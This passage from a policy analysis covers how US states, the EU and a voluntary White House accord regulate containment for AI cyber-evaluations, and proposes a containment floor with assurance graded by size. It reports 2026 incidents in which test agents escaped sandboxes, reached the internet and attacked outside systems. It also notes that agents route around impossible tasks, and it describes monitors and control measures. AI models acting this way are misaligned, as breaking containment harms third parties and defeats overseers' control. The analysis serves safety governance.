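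According to an analysis by the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill covered models below the computing threshold and let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covers. Amendments removed both provisions. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

### What each threshold gets wrong

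Thresholds based on training compute don't cover dangerous work by organisations that have trained no models, such as Irregular, however many tests they run. Better training methods can also bring a dangerous model below the threshold. If the tenfold yearly fall in costs that Ball expected came entirely from using less computing power, a capability that took 5 × 10^26 operations one year would take 5 × 10^25 the next. A new developer could then build a model with that capability without becoming a frontier developer in any of the three states.

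A computing threshold can also cover a harmless project. Suppose a group of national libraries trains a general-purpose model on old newspapers, using slightly more than 10^26 operations, and the model is poor at hacking and biology. The libraries would still count as frontier developers. They would have little to do under the state laws, but in Europe they would have to persuade the Commission that the model posed no systemic risk or meet all the duties in Article 55.

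A revenue threshold misses companies that have plenty of money but little or no revenue. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model as capable as OpenAI's and run the same cyber tests. It would need no framework or audit until its revenue passed $500 million, although it could easily pay for both. The requirements would then apply from the following calendar year, because the laws use the previous year's revenue.

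Revenue can also overstate the resources behind a modest project. Some large universities take in billions of dollars a year from tuition, grants and hospitals. If one used a single large grant to train a model above the computing threshold, California's definition could make it a large frontier developer, even if its AI group had 20 staff and never gave the model any tools. New York's academic exemption would probably apply to it.

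The states avoid some of these unnecessary burdens by requiring a developer to pass both thresholds before the heaviest duties apply. The libraries would escape the framework requirement if their revenue was low enough. But requiring both also exempts every dangerous project that falls below either threshold. Requiring only one would cover more of these projects, but it would also cover any company with $500 million in revenue, including supermarkets that had never trained a model.

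The EU can correct individual mistakes by adding a small model to the category or removing a large one. This discretion makes its rules harder to predict and requires officials who can judge a model's capabilities. It also covers only the classification of models. Neither revenue nor training compute measures the danger of a particular test, which also depends on the model's tools, its safeguards and the number of runs.

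### Lighter paperwork or weaker safety?

A law could reduce a university's paperwork without lowering its safety requirements. The university might write two pages about its sandbox where a lab writes a hundred, but it would still need an equally secure sandbox for the same test.

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, so an exemption mainly saves a small developer from writing and filing documents. All three laws also say that their duties add to any others a developer has, so a small evaluator that left a connection open could still be liable for negligence.

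The exemption has some effect on safety, because a large developer must publish a framework and follow it, while a smaller one has no such enforceable duty. New York also exempts universities from reporting incidents, so the state might never learn of a serious accident in academic research, and other groups would miss a report they could learn from. But this exemption does not change the standard of care that a university owes to anyone its models might harm.

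The EU's AI Act bases safety duties on a model's presumed danger and makes some allowance for company size in how firms comply. Below the Act's threshold, a provider has no duty under Article 55 to evaluate its model for systemic risks or reduce them, unless the Commission designates the model. Above the threshold, a small company has the same basic duties as Google, though the Act allows small firms simpler ways to comply with the code of practice. Fines can take a larger share of a small company's turnover. A company with €50 million in turnover could in theory owe €15 million, or 30 percent, while the maximum for a company with more than €500 million is 3 percent.

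### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee responsible for safety, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

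The accord has no threshold, but only large companies signed it, so it also separates them from small ones. It is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Courts can't enforce it as an agreement, but someone suing a signatory for negligence could cite it, as with other voluntary standards.

An external auditor could make a real difference if the companies let it inspect their test environments and publish its findings. Illinois requires publication and can fine a lab that skips its audit. A company that broke the accord would risk embarrassment and the president's displeasure.

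### Which duties apply to whom

In the table, "the lab" means one that has trained a model above both computing thresholds, earns more than $500 million a year, sells its models in Europe and has signed the accord. The small evaluator and the university group test other people's models and have trained none above the thresholds.

| Duty | In force in July 2026? | Frontier lab | Small evaluator | University group |
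|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | California only | Yes | No | No |
| Report the most serious incidents to a state | California only | Yes, but probably not a break-in that injures nobody | No | No |
| Have a yearly independent audit | No; Illinois from 2028 | Yes | No | No |
| Reduce systemic risks and secure the model | EU | Yes, though its application to unreleased models is disputed | No | No |
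| Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office | EU | Yes, possibly including a break-in during a test | No | No |
| Follow the White House accord | No; signed in September | Voluntary | No | No |
| Take reasonable care under tort law | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

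## What due diligence could require at each size

A small evaluator or university group that tests other people's models has only a general duty to take reasonable care, and no law spells out what that means for a cyber test. One option is to set a minimum level of containment that depends on the experiment and applies to anyone who runs it. Larger organisations, and those that do more runs, would then have to provide more evidence that their containment works.

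This would partly satisfy supporters of each of the main views. Every organisation would have to give other people's servers the same basic protection, and wealthy labs would also have to test more, document more and admit more inspectors. Legislators could instead choose a simpler rule, either applying one standard to everyone in every respect or scaling the whole standard to an organisation's means.

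### A floor that depends on the experiment

Anthropic wrote something close to a common floor in August 2026. It asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a list of practices, and it has resumed outside cyber tests on that basis. Anthropic asks for five main things:

1. **No internet by default.** The sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and the passwords for that service stay outside the sandbox.
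2. **A verified environment.** The tester confirms this configuration before every evaluation. The model also searches the sandbox for weaknesses, offline and under close human supervision, before the real test begins.
3. **Solvable tasks.** The tester confirms that each task has a solution in principle, because agents that cannot finish a task often look for a way round it.
4. **Written scope.** Every prompt states the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.
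5. **Live monitoring.** A monitor that knows the scope watches the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends any run that goes outside it.

Anthropic wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. In Irregular's tests, the models were told they had no internet access when they did, which may have led them to doubt that the systems they found were real. An instruction still applies if someone has left a connection open.

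The practices are the same for every partner, whatever its size or budget, and Anthropic says it follows them internally. They do not apply to customers whose models have the usual safeguards. Whether an organisation must comply therefore depends on how dangerous its experiment is, as it would under a biosafety rule.

However, the list is a private arrangement, so it binds only organisations that want Anthropic's unreleased models. A university group that downloads an open-weight model has made no such commitment. Anthropic also describes promises by its partners but no inspections of them. A public minimum standard would have to cover everyone who runs this kind of test, and someone would have to check that they comply.

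The requirement for solvable tasks is probably the hardest to meet. Irregular sometimes sets a model an impossible task and scores the techniques it tries, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* It may also be hard to tell whether a task meant to be solvable actually is. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that its agents discussed on their improvised message board during the July incident.

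A task that no model has solved may still be solvable, so someone has to check it. At two hours each, checking all 898 tasks would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person. The benchmark's developers could do this once and share the results with every tester. If a test needs an impossible task, the tester could tell the model that it may stop and report that it is stuck.

Some tests need internet access. For those, Anthropic works with the evaluator to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes out of scope. A public rule could require the tester to show that its monitor works before opening the connection.

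### More proof from organisations that run more tests

A clean record is one form of assurance, and its value depends on the number of runs. If an organisation does *n* independent runs without a break-in, it can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. At a rate of exactly 3/*n*, the chance of a clean record would be

(1 − 3/*n*)^*n* ≈ 5 percent.

In the invented example, one in 20,000 uncontained runs ends in a break-in. Showing a lower rate from the record alone would take 60,000 runs without a break-in. A lab with 150,000 runs a year would complete that many in about five months. An evaluator with 10,000 runs a year would need six years, and a university group with 300 would need 200 years. A regulator can therefore ask a lab for statistics that a small group could not produce, and ask the small group to let someone test its sandbox instead.

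A lab's incident statistics can be misleading because runs that share a faulty setting tend to fail together. Four of the six runs in Anthropic's first three incidents belonged to the same incident, according to The Blaze's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). Incidents also go uncounted if nobody searches the records for them. Labs therefore need to deliberately attack their own sandboxes as well as count incidents.

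OpenAI and Anthropic have announced several measures that could serve as a starting list for the largest labs. Some of them strengthen the containment itself. An evaluator that does as many runs as a lab would have to adopt those too, because they would cost it as little per run as they would cost the lab.

| Measure | In place, according to the labs | Promised or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, overlapping controls | OpenAI surrounds frontier training with sandboxes, virtual machines and network barriers. Anthropic has moved high-risk internal cyber tests to stronger isolation. | At the end of August, Anthropic was still correcting sandbox settings that its models had taken advantage of. |
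| Continual testing of the environment | Both labs have their own models try to escape. | OpenAI plans further investment in monitoring for security breaches. |
| Alerts that pause a run | OpenAI's staff must pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes. Anthropic's monitor blocks the action and ends the task. | OpenAI wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems. |
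| Written safety cases | OpenAI links every research job that uses agents to an approved safety case. | OpenAI still regards safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation as an aspiration. |
| Outside evaluators on site | Anthropic has given six METR employees access. OpenAI has signed agreements with four organisations. | OpenAI's evaluators have reports to come, and some of Anthropic's partnerships are at an early stage. |

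OpenAI reported that it expected staff to pause an activity when nobody resolved an alert in time, and that it was still working on software to end a test if nobody answered. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described the pause as automatic. By November OpenAI had automated one important case, so that work now stops if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

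For other severe alerts, a run could continue for about an hour before OpenAI triggered its stopping system, which it advertises as taking 35 seconds. The company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that the monitoring requires extra computing power equal to 20 percent of that used to run the models it watches.

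OpenAI enforces the requirement for a safety case through its stopping system. Raj explains that each research job needs an identification number before it can get any output from a model, and the system checks that number again as the job runs. These checks show that a job has an approved safety case, but someone outside the research team has to read the safety case critically to judge whether it is any good.

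Outside evaluators could do this if there were enough of them. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the METR employees at Anthropic have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, and wants the number of evaluators to grow with the models' capability.

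OpenAI's arrangement is also modest. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, a total of two person-years. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged.

What the evaluators examine matters more for containment than how many of them there are. According to ITPro's description of the four assignments at OpenAI, Apollo looks for models that work covertly against their developers and checks whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect them, METR studies alignment and monitoring, Transluce looks for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire analyses models during training. Apollo and METR therefore examine monitoring, one of the five layers of containment, but none of the four is assigned to check whether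 the sandboxes are closed. To show due diligence, a lab could invite an outside team to test its isolation and publish the result.

Who pays the evaluators affects how far their findings can be trusted. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation work inside Anthropic, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that such evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with frontier labs. A consulting firm that helps companies adopt AI may struggle to meet that condition. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

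### A lab's duty to check its contractors

A lab that sends a model to an outside evaluator should have to do its own check of the evaluator's environment. Irregular's chief executive said in EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026) that the isolation controls had not been configured and that the company corrected this the same day. Some of the richest companies in the world had not noticed the fault.

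A signed promise from the evaluator would not be enough. Anthropic and Irregular had misunderstood each other about internet access, and an evaluator who thinks a connection is supposed to be open could verify the environment and find nothing wrong. Someone from the lab who knows what the prompt tells the model needs to be involved. The duty could have four parts:

- Before the first run, an engineer from the lab tries to reach the internet from inside the sandbox.
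- The engineer triggers the monitor on purpose, to see whether it alerts someone and ends the run.
- The contract gives the lab the records of every run, and requires the evaluator to report faults promptly, including faults that another client discovered.
- The lab repeats the checks whenever the evaluator changes the environment.

Each check would be more valuable if clients shared the faults they found. Suppose each of Irregular's four clients had an even chance of spotting the open connection, independently of the others, and that if any client spotted it, the others were warned. The chance that all four would miss it would be one in 16 (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The benefit disappears if each client assumes that another has checked.

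The labs cannot easily switch suppliers. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică* describes Irregular as one of only a few companies that specialise in advanced security tests of AI models, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are continuing to work with it. With so few suppliers, the labs could share the cost of one thorough inspection of each. Each lab should still test the connection for itself, because that takes little time and a joint inspector's mistake could affect every lab.

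The evaluator would still have its own duty, because the minimum standard would apply to whoever runs the environment. The lab's check would be a second safeguard against the same mistake.

### How a small organisation could meet the floor

A small organisation can comply with the minimum standard without building all the required containment itself. It can use someone else's environment, choose a safer model or leave the test to others.

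Some labs already **host outside evaluators**. METR has places at Anthropic, and OpenAI is giving Apollo the tools and computing power it needs. The lab then pays for containment, and the evaluators don't need their own sandbox.

A hosted group gives up some independence. Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in that tier for now. METR, in the highest tier, needs no approval and may publicly dispute any redactions. At OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. A five-person group with little bargaining power would probably start on the stricter terms. Hosting is therefore better for studying how a model behaves than for investigating the lab itself.

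**A shared facility** would let several groups split the fixed costs. Irregular is in effect a commercial version, since four labs used its test environment. The drawback is that one fault can affect every client, as it did at Irregular. A regulator should therefore base the required level of assurance on the facility's total number of runs. If 20 groups each did 300 runs there, the facility would have to provide the proof expected of an organisation that did 6,000.

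**A government-run facility** could work the same way with public money. The UK's AI Security Institute already runs such environments for its tests, and a government could open similar ones to universities. Public ownership would not guarantee good containment, as the institute's own incident in July showed, so these facilities would have to meet the same minimum standard.

Such a facility could cost little compared with what the labs already plan to spend. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest $2 billion or more over five years. One percent of that would be at least $4 million a year, enough to pay for the $3 million containment system in the hypothetical example. Anthropic has said that funding for outside evaluation should eventually come from "pooled or government sources".

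**Using a less dangerous model** may answer the research question just as well. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. It starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations and has separate measures for models that reach the frontier. A university group could likewise start with written questions and give the model hacking tools only once minimum containment measures were in place. A less dangerous model doesn't help a group whose question is about the strongest models.

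**Not running the test** is the last resort, and even rich labs have had to accept it. When OpenAI tightened its security requirements in August, its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said people would be "unable to proceed with their workloads" until the work was done (Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*). Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models after its own incidents, and told Axios that pausing some training gave it time to add live monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes (Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). A university group without funding might wait indefinitely, however, because it can't pay engineers to end the wait as a rich lab can.

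### One evaluation, three organisations

Suppose a frontier lab, a 50-person evaluator and a five-person university group each run the same cyber evaluation with reduced safeguards. The lab tests its own unreleased model, the evaluator tests a model that a lab has supplied, and the group tests an open-weight model of similar ability. The lab does 150,000 runs a year, the evaluator 10,000 and the group 300.

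All three must meet the same minimum standard. They must keep the sandbox off the internet, check it before the evaluation, confirm that the tasks are solvable, write down the scope and use a monitor that can end a run. After a break-in, they must stop testing, warn the victim and report what happened. The group has one advantage because it can run an open-weight model on its own machines, and the sandbox then needs no outside connection.

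Live monitoring looks like the hardest part for a group of five, since someone has to answer the alerts. If each run takes a day and the group does 30 at once, it can finish all 300 runs in ten days. That requires 240 hours of monitoring, or 48 hours per person. A lab that tests all year needs a permanent rota.

What they must show is different:

| | Frontier lab | 50-person evaluator | University group |
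|---|---|---|---|
| Before the evaluation | A written safety case, approved by people outside the research team | The results of its checks, sent to the lab that supplied the model | A two-page record of its checks, read by a colleague from another group |
| During the year | Continual attacks on its own sandboxes, and statistics on all its runs | A yearly test of the sandbox by an outside team | Complete records of its runs, kept for inspection |
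| Access for outsiders | Evaluators on site who can publish their findings | Visits from clients' engineers, and a published summary of the yearly test | Visits from the university's safety officers |

The next table gives a rough idea of the yearly cost. The figures are invented, except for the cost of monitoring software, which is based on OpenAI's estimate of 20 percent, applied to runs that each use $100 of computing power.

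| | Frontier lab | 50-person evaluator | University group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated machines | $3,000,000 | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Checks before evaluations | $300,000 | $50,000 | $4,000 |
| Monitoring software | $3,000,000 | $200,000 | $6,000 |
| People to answer alerts | $1,500,000 | $300,000 | $12,000 |
| Assurance | $6,000,000 | $250,000 | $5,000 |
| **Total** | **$13,800,000** | **$1,100,000** | **$57,000** |
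| Cost per run | $92 | $110 | $190 |

If the lab's annual budget is $20 billion, the evaluator's $20 million and the group's $1 million, the totals are 0.07, 5.5 and 5.7 percent of their budgets. Even with lighter assurance, the two smaller organisations still spend a larger share. For the group, the floor alone costs $52,000, or about $173 per run. This is less than the $400 of expected harm that disconnection alone avoids in the invented example, so the Hand formula would require the floor too.

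The lab's isolated machines are the $3 million containment system, which costs it $20 per run and removes the last $100 of expected harm per run. The same system would cost the evaluator $300 per run, three times the benefit. The evaluator would have to buy it only under a rule like ALARP, and only if the regulator used a factor above 3. For the group, the cost would be 100 times the benefit. The number of runs therefore still affects how much containment each organisation owes above the floor.

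### Compared with two simpler standards

A fully uniform standard would require the same assurance from everyone as well as the same containment. It would be easier to write and leave no thresholds to argue about, but any single level of assurance would be far too much for one organisation or far too little for another. The lab's level would cost the group $6 million, six times its budget, while the group's level would let a lab with 150,000 runs comply with a two-page record.

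A standard based only on an organisation's resources would require too little of the small group. If each organisation had to spend 1 percent of its budget on containment, the lab would spend $200 million, more than 14 times its containment cost in the table. The group would spend $10,000, which would not pay for its isolated machines, and it could run the test with a live connection and still comply.

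Combining a floor with graded assurance also has problems. A regulator that counts runs has to define a run, and an organisation could lower its count by merging ten short tests into one long one, so hours of testing might be a better measure. A lab could also divide its work among subsidiaries to stay in a lower category, unless the regulator counted them together. Any threshold also gives organisations just below it a reason to stay there.

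Someone also has to write the minimum standard and keep it up to date. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. OpenAI's leaders have separately proposed common standards that would require a company to prove its safeguards adequate before its models passed each capability threshold, but they leave open who would enforce them. To stop the labs from setting a minimum that only they can afford to meet, small groups would need seats on any such body, and a regulator would need the power to change its rules.

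### Which failures of 2026 it would have caught

This minimum standard would probably have prevented the break-ins from Irregular's environment. Trying to open a web page from inside the sandbox before an evaluation would have shown that it was connected to the internet. If Irregular had missed this, the client lab's own check could have caught it.

The floor would also have changed the AI Security Institute's test in July. The institute wanted internet access, which would have required it to show first that it could detect and halt a run that left its scope. It had no live monitoring at the time, so it would have had to postpone the test or add a monitor.

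OpenAI's July breach is harder to judge, because OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, and a check before each evaluation might well have missed flaws that nobody knew about. But OpenAI was not running its monitors for reading a model's reasoning on those tests. A monitor that ended any run outside its scope could have stopped the June 27 test without on-call staff having to decide. Before restarting on July 7, OpenAI would have had to write down why it believed the sandbox would now contain its agents, and a good reviewer would have asked what else the agents had been doing.

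This is more optimistic than the evidence strictly allows. OpenAI replayed the incident to test its monitors, and used hindsight to make the monitors in its investigation better at recognising the same kinds of behaviour. A monitor running in June might have missed some of that behaviour.

Assurance requirements can address slow discovery. Anthropic's January incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and a rule requiring labs to search their records regularly would have shortened that. Neither the floor nor graded assurance would have made Irregular or Google tell the public sooner. That would take a reporting rule that covers break-ins even when nobody is injured.

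Anthropic's practices fit these failures because it wrote them in response. The escape at OpenAI on September 20 is a fairer test because it came after both labs had announced new controls. According to OpenAI, a model in training got limited internet access through a faulty network setting, and the company then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Anthropic's practices cover cyber evaluations, so they would not have applied to this training run. A public floor should cover training as well. A check of the settings might have found the fault, though OpenAI had been tightening its network for two months and had missed it. Monitoring worked better, raising an alert within 15 minutes. If California is right that the run then continued for two hours, a monitor able to end it would have made the most difference.
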